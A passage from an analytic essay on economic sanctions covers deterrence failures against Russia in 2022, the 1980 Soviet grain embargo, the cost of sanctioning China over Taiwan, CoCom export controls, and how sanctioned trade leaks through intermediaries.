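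The United States also carried out the threat less automatically than the law suggests. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful, and cut it off again in 1990, once it needed Pakistan less. A government with enough strategic value could therefore hope for an exemption. Most dependent states lacked that value, and losing American support would have hurt them long before they had a weapon.

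### The threats to Russia

Russia, by contrast, already had nuclear weapons, needed no American protection and had lived under Western sanctions since it seized Crimea in 2014. On 7 December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, President Biden warned Vladimir Putin on a video call that the United States and its allies would respond to an escalation with "strong economic and other measures". Five days later the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised "massive consequences and severe cost". On 20 February 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris said the threatened sanctions were meant to deter Russia. Russia invaded four days later, and Biden said that day that no one had expected sanctions to prevent anything.

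Vagueness is the weakest explanation for this failure. The threats were vague in places, since Western governments did not publish a full list of measures and Biden suggested in January that the allies might disagree about how to respond to a "minor incursion". That could have mattered if Russia had moved only into the eastern regions that its proxies partly held. But Putin sent troops towards Kyiv, which nobody in Moscow could have mistaken for a minor incursion.

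It is more plausible that Russia did not believe the threats, at least about how severe the sanctions would be. The response to the seizure of Crimea had been limited, and Europe depended on Russian gas. Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, about half the total. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said in March that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. He had reasons to portray Russia as the injured party, but its reserve holdings support his claim. In the years before the invasion, Russia had sharply reduced its dollar holdings while keeping about a third of its reserves in euros. It seems to have prepared for American sanctions but not expected the Europeans to go as far.

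Putin may also have thought that restraint would gain him little. On 18 February he said that the West would impose sanctions in any case, because it wanted to hold back Russia's development. This was convenient to say in public, and he may not have believed it. If he did, the threat had much less effect on him, because sanctions deter an attack only to the extent that attacking makes them more likely.

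The remaining possibility is that Putin wanted control of Ukraine enough to accept the sanctions that followed. Russia did not withdraw when it learned how severe they were. Hovi and colleagues' reasoning implies that a government that had merely misjudged the sanctions would reverse course once it saw its mistake, provided the sanctions were painful enough and it expected relief in return. But Russia could redirect much of its trade, which reduced the pain, and it had little assurance that the West would lift the sanctions if it withdrew. Withdrawing from a war also harms a ruler far more than never starting it. So Russia's persistence is good evidence that sanctions could not end the war, and weaker evidence that a clearer threat could not have prevented it.

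The threat of sanctions probably failed to deter Putin mainly because he valued his aim so highly, and partly because he did not believe the sanctions would be so large. He also seems to have expected a quick victory, which would have meant fewer losses and given Western governments less time to agree on a response.

Records of what Putin's advisers told him before the invasion could settle much of this. If they forecast a freeze on the reserves, disbelief about the sanctions does not explain why he invaded. If they predicted sanctions like those of 2014, a specific threat to the reserves might have had some chance of deterring him, although it would also have given Russia time to move the money. Evidence that officials were trying to work out which kinds of attack would bring heavy sanctions would strengthen the case for vague threats. If advisers told him that heavy sanctions were coming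 whatever he did, the lack of assurance that he could avoid them by holding back would be more to blame.

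## Whether imposers will bear the cost and stay together

Before February 2022, Putin had two reasons to doubt that Western governments would hurt themselves to hurt Russia. Europe depended on Russian gas, and the United States had abandoned an earlier costly embargo on Moscow within sixteen months, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

### The grain embargo of 1980

Under a five-year agreement, the Soviet Union could buy 8 million tons of American wheat and corn a year without asking Washington's permission. In October 1979, after a disastrous Soviet harvest, Washington offered it 25 million tons for the coming year. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 4 January 1980 President Carter withdrew the 17 million tons above the agreement's 8 million.

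Carter acted before he had any partners. The other big exporters sent representatives to Washington eight days later, and Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, reports that all of them except Argentina promised not to replace the American grain. But they would not accept specific ceilings, only "traditional or historic levels" of sales, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), a secret assessment written a year into the embargo. This turned out to mean as much as in any earlier year, or more. The CIA's figures, in millions of tons for years ending in September, show who filled the gap:

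| Supplier | Expected in 1979/80 before the embargo | Delivered in 1979/80 | Forecast for 1980/81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| All suppliers | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |

Before the 1980 embargo, the United States was due to supply 72 percent of Soviet grain imports. The embargo cut off two thirds of that share but left the Soviet Union only 23 percent short. The Soviet government then drew down its stocks, which limited the fall in animal feed to about 2 percent and in meat production to 3 percent. Zeimetz, in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, also finds little short-term effect on Soviet livestock.

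The other exporters only partly kept their promises, but their cooperation still helped the embargo. In January 1980 American analysts predicted that Moscow could replace 12 to 15 million tons of grain if the other exporters ignored the embargo, and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. It replaced about 8.6 million. By the end of the year, though, Argentina had signed a five-year supply deal with Moscow. Canada and Australia were angry about Washington's grain agreement with China, which they thought broke an American promise to stay out of their usual markets. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to import as much grain in 1980/81 as its ports could handle, with or without the embargo.

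The cost to the United States as a whole was modest. Corn fell from $2.63 to $2.30 a bushel in the first week, but had recovered by early February and passed $3.40 in August. Wheat took until September to recover. The government spent $2.5 to $3 billion taking over exporters' contracts, buying grain and paying farmers to store more of it. Cochrane expected the government to get about half of that back.

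The political damage was much greater because the losses fell on one group. Jentleson notes that exports took 40 percent of American grain output by 1980, up from 21 percent in 1963, when farmers were doing well and few were keen to sell to Moscow. In 1980 farming was in a deep recession, and anger in the farm states contributed to Carter's defeat. Farmers also remembered earlier interruptions to exports. farmdoc daily (2018) counts four American bans or pauses on farm exports in seven years, three of them meant to hold down prices or conserve supplies at home. It says they probably did more damage together than separately.

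Ronald Reagan had promised during the campaign to end the embargo. In his statement ending it on 24 April 1981, he called it an "ineffective national policy" whose burden had fallen unfairly on farmers (Reagan Library, 1981). He said he had waited three months so that Moscow would not mistake the decision for weakness. Joseph Luns, NATO's secretary-general, thought Moscow would be pleased anyway and said publicly that the decision "has weakened the position of the United States", as Gutman reported in *Reagan’s grain decision still mystifies*. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had advised against lifting the embargo.

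In 1983 the administration went further and offered Moscow a new long-term agreement "to reaffirm our reliability as a supplier of grain", according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1983). Reagan signed an agreement that year pledging never to impose such an embargo again, according to Jentleson. Grain was the one American export the Soviet Union relied on heavily, so Reagan was giving up his best economic threat in exchange for farmers' confidence.

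### Europe without Russian gas

European governments had far more to lose in 2022. Russia had supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021, along with much of its oil and coal. The EU banned Russian coal from August 2022 and most seaborne crude oil from December. It exempted pipeline oil, which Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic could not easily replace.

The EU did not ban Russian pipeline gas. Russia made most of the cuts in supply, first to countries that refused to pay in roubles and then through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany. In August 2022 the European benchmark price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the normal level before 2021. The research institute Bruegel calculated that EU governments set aside well over €600 billion between September 2021 and early 2023 to shield households and firms from energy costs. That sum measures public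 support rather than lost output, and it includes help for a price rise that began before the invasion.

Contrary to the sceptics' prediction, European voters did not force their governments to drop the sanctions, and every EU member kept voting to renew them, though Hungary often demanded something in return. But this is weaker evidence of European resolve than it seems, because Russia itself cut gas supplies. Europe would have faced most of the shortage with or without its sanctions, and dropping them might not have brought the gas back.

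Imposers also face the one-time cost of adjusting that Morgan and Kobayashi describe for targets. Once Germany had built terminals for liquefied gas and signed contracts with other suppliers, it had less to gain from returning to Russian gas. In January 2026 the EU adopted a regulation to phase out the remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027. Hungary and Slovakia opposed it but could not block it, because the EU had written it as a trade measure, which needs only a qualified majority, rather than as a sanction, which needs unanimity.

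None of this helped to deter the invasion, because Putin had to judge Europe by its dependence at the end of 2021, before it had done most of its adjusting.

### What sanctions on China would cost

China's economy is about ten times the size of Russia's. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates what the G7 would put at risk by sanctioning China in a crisis short of war. Such a crisis could be a Chinese "quarantine" that restricts ships and planes travelling to Taiwan.

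| Measure | What the estimate counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China's central bank and four largest banks | Trade and investment flows at immediate risk | about $3 trillion |
| Export controls on chemicals, metals, electronics, aviation and shipbuilding | Trade in both directions, by where the value was added | at least $378 billion |
| Sanctions on China's two main aerospace companies | G7 exports of aerospace goods | about $2.2 billion |
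| The same, with Chinese retaliation | Further G7 exports of aircraft and parts | about $33 billion |

The four banks do not publish how much foreign trade they settle, so the study reached its $3 trillion figure by assuming that their share of it matches their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. The figure leaves out China's foreign reserves, which the sanctions would also freeze. It measures payments that sanctions could disrupt, which is not the same as lost income. Traders would move to other banks, and the study expects China to avoid a balance of payments crisis because it exports more than it imports.

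According to the study, sanctions on this scale would hurt both sides so much that they would be a less credible deterrent. Broad export controls have a similar problem. Over fifteen million Chinese jobs depend on exports in the five industries, but G7 exports to those industries support about 1.3 million jobs in the G7, and individual governments have particular firms to protect. Germany has large chemical investments in China, and Japan has close ties to China in electronics. The study therefore predicts narrower measures against firms that need Western parts and have few Western customers. These would be easier to agree on but would hurt China less.

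A follow-up study in 2024 also considered China's possible responses. It estimated that a moderate scenario would put more than $79 billion of American exports of goods and services at risk, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports*. The South China Morning Post quotes the study's comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side has to expect that the other can strike back.

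These totals can overstate how much sanctions would add to the cost of an invasion, because war would disrupt much of the same trade before anyone imposed them. Rhodium had earlier estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year at direct risk. If a firm can no longer ship its goods through a war zone, a ban on shipping them costs it nothing more. So the additional cost of sanctions is probably lower after an invasion than in a quarantine, when most trade is still moving. Nearly all the officials and experts the researchers consulted thought sanctions would follow if China seized Taiwan by force, but they still disagreed about what else should trigger them. This suggests that the threat of sanctions is most credible against an invasion, when China's stake is also likely to be highest.

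Researchers at the Hoover Institution have proposed preparing an economic plan for such a crisis in advance. They argue that a workable plan would strengthen deterrence even if governments could adopt it only in an emergency. They expect Washington to tighten controls on critical products such as semiconductors, but what should happen to ordinary trade is a harder question. China sold $427 billion of goods to the United States in 2023 and bought $148 billion, so after a complete break the United States would have to replace far more in imports than in export sales.

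### When the target retaliates

Countersanctions are restrictions that a target imposes in return. Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* counts every case in the TIES data for 1945 to 2005 in which a target sanctioned the imposer within a year. The paper's statistical model also covers threats that imposers never carried out, since weaker states may back down for fear of retaliation.

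Targets rarely imposed countersanctions. Without an international organisation's support for the sanctions, the predicted chance was about 1 percent when the imposers' economy was over a hundred times the size of the target's, and about 12 percent when it was less than a third of the size. With that support, the chance stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 percent whatever the relative size of the economies. Mertens suggests that an organisation's support makes retaliation look less legitimate and warns the target that more states may join in. In 2015, for example, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose over $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States in a dispute about meat labels, and the United States did not retaliate.

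Suppose an embargo costs an imposer 40 and retaliation would cost it another 100. Its expected cost is 52 if the chance of retaliation is 12 percent, and just under 42 if the chance is 1.7 percent. But the lower chance may arise because organisations prefer to back sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway. Mertens tries to correct for this but cannot rule it out with his data. Sanctions against China also cannot get the most authoritative backing, that of the UN Security Council, because China can veto its resolutions.

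His main measure of strength is the size of the economy, which would have been a poor guide in 2025. The American economy was larger than China's, but China refined about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell some products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, even from one foreign country to another. The United States had long claimed similar control over foreign goods made with American technology.

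President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent from 1 November. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and both sides retreated. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut a tariff on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April for seven rare earths. Both suspensions run until about 10 November 2026, when the rules return unless the two governments extend the truce.

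China won the suspension of an American export rule before the most far-reaching of its own controls had taken effect, which fits the finding that most concessions come at the threat stage. But China gave something up too, and Trump's tariff threat makes it hard to say which side yielded more. The episode matters for a coalition considering sanctions over Taiwan because it showed that Beijing could make an American export restriction expensive within weeks. Using this power also has a drawback for China, since every threat gives its customers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

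### How leading states win partners

A government asked to join an embargo has to worry that the leading state will later make a deal with the target, in which case the government will have lost customers for nothing. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examined how leading states overcome this fear, using the cases collected by Hufbauer and his colleagues along with several detailed histories. She found that other states were more likely to join when the leading state bore visible costs itself and when it worked through an international institution.

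A leader that visibly bears costs shows that it is serious and less likely to desert its partners. Institutions help hold a coalition together because their members have to deal with one another on many other issues. In April 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, the European Community banned Argentine imports, although only Britain had a claim to the islands. Britain was negotiating with the same governments over farm prices and its payments to the Community's budget, so each side could trade favours on other issues. Italy and Ireland pulled out of the ban in May, after the fighting had become deadly, but the others kept it up. Jentleson regards the case as an exception, since it involved a war and an unusually well-organised institution.

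Martin's result on costs has another possible explanation. A leading state accepts heavy losses when it thinks an issue is important, and its allies may think so too. In that case, they might have joined the sanctions even if the leader had lost nothing.

The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and Cuba that it had lifted under negotiated agreements. Rosenberg and Tama (2019) argue in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* that this made allies less willing to join later measures, because they feared Washington might again abandon a common position and leave them with less influence.

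Early research suggested that partners do not make sanctions work better. In the Hufbauer data, sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded less often. This could be another selection effect, because a lead state can handle an easy target alone and recruits partners mainly against difficult ones. Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan proposed in 2002 that coalitions also struggle to agree on what they want, particularly when several issues are involved. Drezner put more weight on enforcement. He found in 2000 that members of informal coalitions tend to backslide after sanctions begin, and that institutions help prevent this.

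In 2009 Navin Bapat and Morgan repeated the comparison with the larger TIES dataset and got the opposite result, with multilateral sanctions succeeding more often than unilateral ones. Multilateral sanctions did best when the imposers had a single issue at stake and an international institution was involved, as Miers and Morgan's reasoning implied. Bapat and Morgan's result deserves more weight because the Hufbauer list contains few threats and many prominent, difficult cases. But institutions also choose which sanctions to support, and neither dataset provides much evidence on whether a large coalition deters better.

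The two sides differ on coalitions in general, but Drezner, Martin, and Bapat and Morgan all find that institutions help. A coalition that improvises an embargo after an invasion, as Carter's did in 1980, lacks that help when it most needs it.

### CoCom

The longest-lasting coalition restriction was on technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which a committee called CoCom ran from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty and met in Paris, largely in secret. Most NATO countries belonged, and Japan joined in 1952. Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced them under its own laws.

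All CoCom members had to agree to add or remove an item, or to allow an exception for a sale of the more sensitive goods. Governments could approve less sensitive sales themselves. Washington could therefore veto its allies' most sensitive exports, but any ally could also block additions to the lists. The United States wanted much broader restrictions than the Europeans, who had traded with eastern Europe before the war and hoped to do so again. Under an American law of 1951, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, but presidents repeatedly waived the penalty. Britain pressed for more trade, and CoCom shortened the lists considerably in 1954 and again in 1958.

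Exceptions made the system tolerable, and when tensions eased in the 1970s, the United States used them more than any other country. After the invasion of Afghanistan, it stopped agreeing to exceptions for significant sales to the Soviet Union. Its allies found this easier to accept because American firms were losing business too.

#### The pipeline dispute

Oil and gas projects mostly fell outside CoCom's lists, so Washington had to win cooperation in other ways. In 1962 and 1963 it persuaded West Germany to block exports of wide pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline and got Italy to reduce its purchases of Soviet oil. Jentleson attributes this to the political and economic leverage the United States then had over both countries.

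By 1981 it had much less. European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law that December, Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made American designs under licence. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies in fulfilling the contracts, and the United States responded by cutting several of those companies off from American equipment and technology. It lifted the sanctions in November, having won only what Jentleson calls "a few face-saving concessions by the allies".

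Europeans had reason to complain, because Reagan was asking them to give up pipeline contracts and future gas supplies a year after he had resumed American grain sales. In July 1982, during the dispute, he authorised officials to discuss additional grain sales with Moscow and said that American farmers would not bear the burden of his policy alone, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1982). The administration argued that grain purchases used up Soviet hard currency, while gas sales would earn it. This distinction was reasonable if the aim was denial, but it did not persuade governments that the United States was sharing the losses. Martin treats the dispute as strong support for her theory.

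#### The Toshiba sale

Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quiet submarine propellers. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine got the equipment past Japanese officials by describing it as a simpler model. The sale became public only in 1987, after an employee of a trading company reported it.

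The contract was worth about $17 million, a tiny fraction of what Western navies would have to spend to detect quieter submarines. Some experts pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage is uncertain. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and barred the parent company from American government contracts for the same period. Japan strengthened its export law and assigned more people to enforce it.

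This response worked better than the pressure over the pipeline. Tokyo had already agreed that the machines belonged on the list, so Washington was asking it to enforce a shared rule, whereas the Europeans had never agreed to give up the pipeline.

CoCom survived these quarrels largely because it required little of its members. They feared the same enemy, the lists covered a small part of their trade, and they could get exceptions for sales that mattered to them. League members, who could not agree on an oil embargo against Italy in 1935, faced a much more expensive choice. But because CoCom was always in force and was designed to deny goods, its record shows only that a coalition can maintain a narrow restriction for decades, which is weak evidence that one could credibly threaten a broad restriction.

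### Why cost weakens a threat and also signals resolve

Timing largely explains why Martin's finding seems to conflict with the estimates for Taiwan, where heavy losses to the imposers made the threat less believable.

Suppose a target thinks an imposer is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. Stopping the act is worth 100 to a determined imposer and 30 to a half-hearted one. Suppose also that an embargo would certainly stop the act and would cost the imposer 50. Only a determined imposer would go through with it, so before the act, the target puts the chance of an embargo at one half. If the embargo begins, the target knows the imposer is determined and should expect the embargo to last.

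If the embargo costs only 10, both kinds will impose it. The target can then be certain that the embargo is coming, but learns nothing from it about whether the imposer would accept larger losses. A costly embargo does give this information, but too late to deter the act, because deterrence depends on what the target believes beforehand. The information may still help to reverse the act or deter the next one. Partners can use it immediately, because they usually decide whether to join after seeing what the leader has done.

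An imposer can get some of the benefit earlier by paying part of the cost in advance. Building its gas terminals before 2022 would have cost Germany money that a half-hearted government might not have spent, and would have made a later break with Russia cheaper. Stockpiles and alternative refineries for rare earths could do the same for a coalition facing China. Promising to compensate the people who would lose most may also help, although Carter's farm programmes show that compensation can fail politically even when it covers much of the loss.

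### Signs that a target believes the threat

Chinese leaders increasingly mention the risk of Western sanctions, according to a 2023 Atlantic Council study, and Beijing is building payment networks that use its own currency. The volume of payments through its main system more than doubled in a few years, though the American equivalent still handled about forty times as many transactions when the study appeared. Beijing evidently takes the threat seriously enough to spend money on these networks, but China would want to rely less on the dollar even if it had no plans for Taiwan. The spending also doesn't show that Beijing expects a coalition to stay together, because the United States could threaten sanctions without any partners.

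A target's preparations against the less obvious members of a coalition would be better evidence that it believes the coalition will act. A target that expected both the United States and Europe to act would sell both dollars and euros, whereas Russia before 2022 sold dollars and kept euros. This test is harder to apply to China, whose reserves of more than $3 trillion are too large to move easily into anything but the currencies of G7 countries. Its purchases are better evidence. If Chinese firms started paying extra to replace European and Japanese components that nobody had yet restricted, and officials had told them to do so because of Taiwan, this would suggest that Beijing expected Europe and Japan to join the coalition.

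When a target tries to split the coalition by offering one member a special deal to stay out, that also suggests it doesn't expect the coalition to fall apart on its own. Currency and bond prices can show what investors believe, as the fall in the Yugoslav currency did in 1921, but investors may be wrong about governments and may fear war as well as sanctions. The target's internal plans are better evidence than either. A war plan that allows for the loss of all G7 trade would show belief in the coalition much more clearly than one that allows only for the loss of American trade.

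A target that believes the threat may still go ahead, and some of its preparations would look the same whether or not it planned to. The best evidence of deterrence would be a target changing only the conduct that the coalition had warned against. If the G7 announced that a customs quarantine of Taiwan would bring sanctions, and China then dropped plans for a quarantine but continued military exercises that the warning did not cover, the threat would be a likely reason. Historians would still need Chinese records to rule out a military reason for dropping the plans.

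## How much trade leaks, and what a near-total embargo achieves

A target can still get much of what it wants even when the coalition against it stays together. After February 2022, Germany, the Netherlands and the other countries restricting exports to Russia almost stopped direct sales of war-critical parts to it, but Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

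### How goods get through

Some leakage is smuggling, though much of the route may be legal. *Busted Sanctions* (2015), by the political scientist Bryan Early, describes how Iran responded in 2012 after the European Union cut it off from the SWIFT payments network. Iran sold gas to Turkey for lira, which it could not easily take home, and Iranians spent the lira on gold. Couriers then flew the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, since each visitor could legally bring in up to fifty kilograms. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The gold disappeared after reaching Dubai, from which more than 200 ships a day left for Iran.

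In re-export, a trader in a third country buys the goods openly and sells them on. Relabelling changes the description of the goods instead of their route. Toshiba Machine did much the same with its milling machines in the 1980s, as do smugglers who now hide AI chips bound for China in dummy servers. The EU bans exports to Russia of some x-ray machines but exempts those for dentists, so a seller has a reason to call an industrial scanner a dental one. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for relabelling in European trade with Russia and its neighbours and found little sign that it mattered overall.

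The last channel involves no evasion. If a Chinese firm sells Russia a Chinese lathe in place of a German one, customs officers have nothing to catch, and only pressure on the firm or its government can stop the sale.

How much trade leaks also depends on the goods. Buyers hardly care which country their crude oil comes from. In the year after the EU's oil embargo and the G7's price cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports to coalition countries fell by about 91 percent, but other buyers took so much more that the total barely changed, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). Specialised machinery is much harder to replace at short notice.

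### Early's sanctions busters

According to Early, most states that undermine sanctions do it for money. Their firms replace the sanctioning country's firms and profit from the lack of competition. A few states do it for political reasons and give the target aid, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Aid is expensive, so Early expects it only from governments with a political stake in the dispute, money to spare and no profitable trade that would serve the same purpose. China does not quite fit this pattern, since it combined aid to Cuba with trade after the Cold War.

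Early's least expected finding is that the profit-seekers are often the imposer's own allies. Britain, Canada and Japan all traded with Cuba under American sanctions. The United Arab Emirates' trade on Iran's behalf accelerated after it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Early thinks an alliance gives political cover to a government that wants to protect its traders. According to Early (2012), in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States*, allies cooperate when they lose little by it, but use that cover when the trade is worth a lot. In his statistics, the most likely sanctions busters are large, open economies close to the target that already have commercial ties to it, and countries allied with either side.

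Early measured the damage in 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, taken from the Hufbauer list. *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) gives his main results. Sanctions were up to 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year if one trade-based buster was helping the target, and Washington was 7 percent more likely to give up on them that year. Suppose sanctions would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of working each year. One buster could cut that to 7 percent, which would lower the chance of success over ten years from 65 percent to 52 percent.

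Foreign aid to the target mattered too. When it rose by about $230 million in a year, sanctions were about 9 percent less likely to succeed and 41 percent more likely to end in failure. When it fell by a similar amount, sanctions were 9 percent more likely to succeed and 30 percent less likely to fail.

Early's figures probably overstate the effect of sanctions busters. Traders seek profit in targets with large markets or good connections, and those targets might have held out anyway. His cases are also sanctions already in force, so they carry the selection effect of the list he drew them from. Other evidence on busting is mixed. Chupilkin and colleagues cite studies that found no sign of it in diverted trade, while Zeng and Peterson (2025), in *Alliances, state preferences, and trade networks*, cite research in which American sanctions improved third countries' compliance with export controls.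 Busting may also vary among allies. *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?* reports that large, long-term American troop deployments reduce it, but only where a formal defence pact exists.

### Measuring the leaks to Russia

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion, so researchers rely on the sales its trading partners report. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), for example, combines the records of 38 countries that accounted for about 80 percent of Russia's trade.

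One way to detect leakage is to look for sudden rises in trade with the target's neighbours. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross the border with few checks. Chupilkin and colleagues found that after March 2022, exports of sanctioned goods from the EU and Britain to these three countries rose roughly 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to appear. The British Ministry of Blockade similarly treated a neutral's imports above the pre-war level as bound for Germany. Comparing sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones is a better test, because a general boom in Kazakhstan would raise imports of both.

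Another method, the mirror comparison, checks one country's recorded exports against the other's recorded imports. The two are usually close. From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded receiving 89 to 110 percent of the brake and other vehicle parts that the EU and Britain recorded sending them. In 2022 the ratio fell to 30 percent. For some engine parts it fell from 95 to 17 percent.

Most likely, goods leave a country such as Germany with papers for one such as Kyrgyzstan, enter Russia in transit and stay there. More than $2 billion of goods a year went missing this way in 2022 and 2023, about half of the unusual increase in exports to the three countries. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and losses of those goods then fell somewhat relative to losses of other goods.

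Rerouting made up for less than 10 percent of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, an estimate that Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov kept in a later version of the study, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025). But for more than 450 product lines, rerouted trade replaced over half of what Russia had lost, and for laptops it exceeded the loss.

Substitutes from other countries mattered more than re-exported European goods. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that, beyond the general decline in trade, the embargo cut EU exports of listed goods to Russia by 73 percent, and by 93 percent for the goods of highest military priority. EU sales of listed goods to Russia fell by about $20 billion in 2022. Sales from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of that fall, and almost all of the smaller further fall in 2023. Ito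 found only limited evidence that these countries were re-exporting European goods.

The figures of 10 percent and one half can both be right because they measure different things. Chupilkin and colleagues' 10 percent covers Western goods rerouted through three neighbours, while Ito's one half covers goods that friendly countries sold Russia, whoever made them. The second figure is the one that matters to a government deciding whether to risk an embargo, since a working Chinese part is as useful to it as a smuggled German one.

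The best recent figures on the 50 types of goods that Russian weapons most depend on come from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026) reported that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had been down by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms factories needed more of them. China now supplies about three quarters of these imports, up from between a quarter and a third before the war.

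China took over almost all of the market for power converters, but the coalition's sales of processors and other chips were replaced mainly by sales from Hong Kong, some of which are probably Western chips resold with a new invoice. Russia may have anticipated the shortage. Its imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands were about $20 million a month in 2021, then jumped to $63 million in December, as the G7 was issuing its threats.

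These figures miss some of the trade. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level records, Kazakhstan's records stop in early 2024, and governments under Western pressure have a reason to hide what they sell. IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes findings that flows of some of these goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025.

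#### Threatening the middlemen

Countries imposing an embargo can also threaten intermediary countries with secondary sanctions, which penalize outsiders for dealing with the target. In 2023, Russia bought an average of $1 million to $10 million of listed electronics from India each month. By June 2024 it was buying $69 million a month. In July the US Treasury's deputy secretary reportedly wrote to India's banking association, hinting at penalties for banks that handled such payments. Purchases still rose to $137 million in August, but fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the threat, though they allow that attempts by the two countries to balance their trade may also have contributed.

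India's banks were easy to pressure because they had far more to lose in dollars than they could earn from the electronics trade with Russia. China was harder to pressure, and it remained Russia's main supplier after Washington authorised these penalties in December 2023.

Russia's case only partly fits Early's theory. Turkey, a NATO member, increased its sales to Russia, as the theory would predict. But most of the big American allies joined the restrictions, and Russia's main supplier was China, an American rival. Early expects such rivals to help with aid, at their own expense, whereas China has apparently been charging Russia high prices.

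### What a leaky restriction still costs

The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) estimates that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for the listed goods than China's other customers did, or four times the price. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

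The two premiums are measured against different prices. If Russia pays $100 for a part, China's other customers pay $25 and the world average is $70, Russia's premium is 300 percent over what China's other customers pay and 43 percent over the world average. The lower figure is closer to what the restrictions cost Russia, which could buy from anyone before 2022.

A factory with $1 million to spend on parts that cost $100 each on the world market can normally buy 10,000. At a 50 percent premium it can buy 6,667, a third fewer, even though nobody has stopped any shipments. The inequality in the first section leaves out this loss because it treats leaked trade as harmless to the target.

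A premium matters much less when the part is a small share of the final product's cost. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 of chips, a 50 percent premium adds $5,000. Even paying four times the usual price would add only $30,000. For military chips, the shortage probably matters more than the price. Machine tools are different because they are expensive. They are the only group on the list that Russia now imports more of than before the war, and it has been paying China a premium of nearly 300 percent for them.

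The premium estimates are less reliable than the trade figures. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that they depend heavily on the method, and Russia was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller batches. Chupilkin and colleagues, using data to the end of 2023, found that the prices of Chinese dual-use and industrial goods sold to Russia had risen only 10 to 15 percent more than those of unsanctioned goods. They measured the change in prices, whereas the KSE Institute measured the level of the premium, over a later period and for a shorter list of goods. Both found that sanctioned goods cost Russia more, but the 300 percent figure overstates how much the sanctions raised prices.

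### The embargo on Iraq

Very little trade leaked through the embargo on Iraq at first. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, except for medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Iraq was unusually easy to isolate because it depended on oil exports, which left the country through a few pipelines and Gulf ports. Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines, and foreign warships patrolled the Gulf. In December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports.

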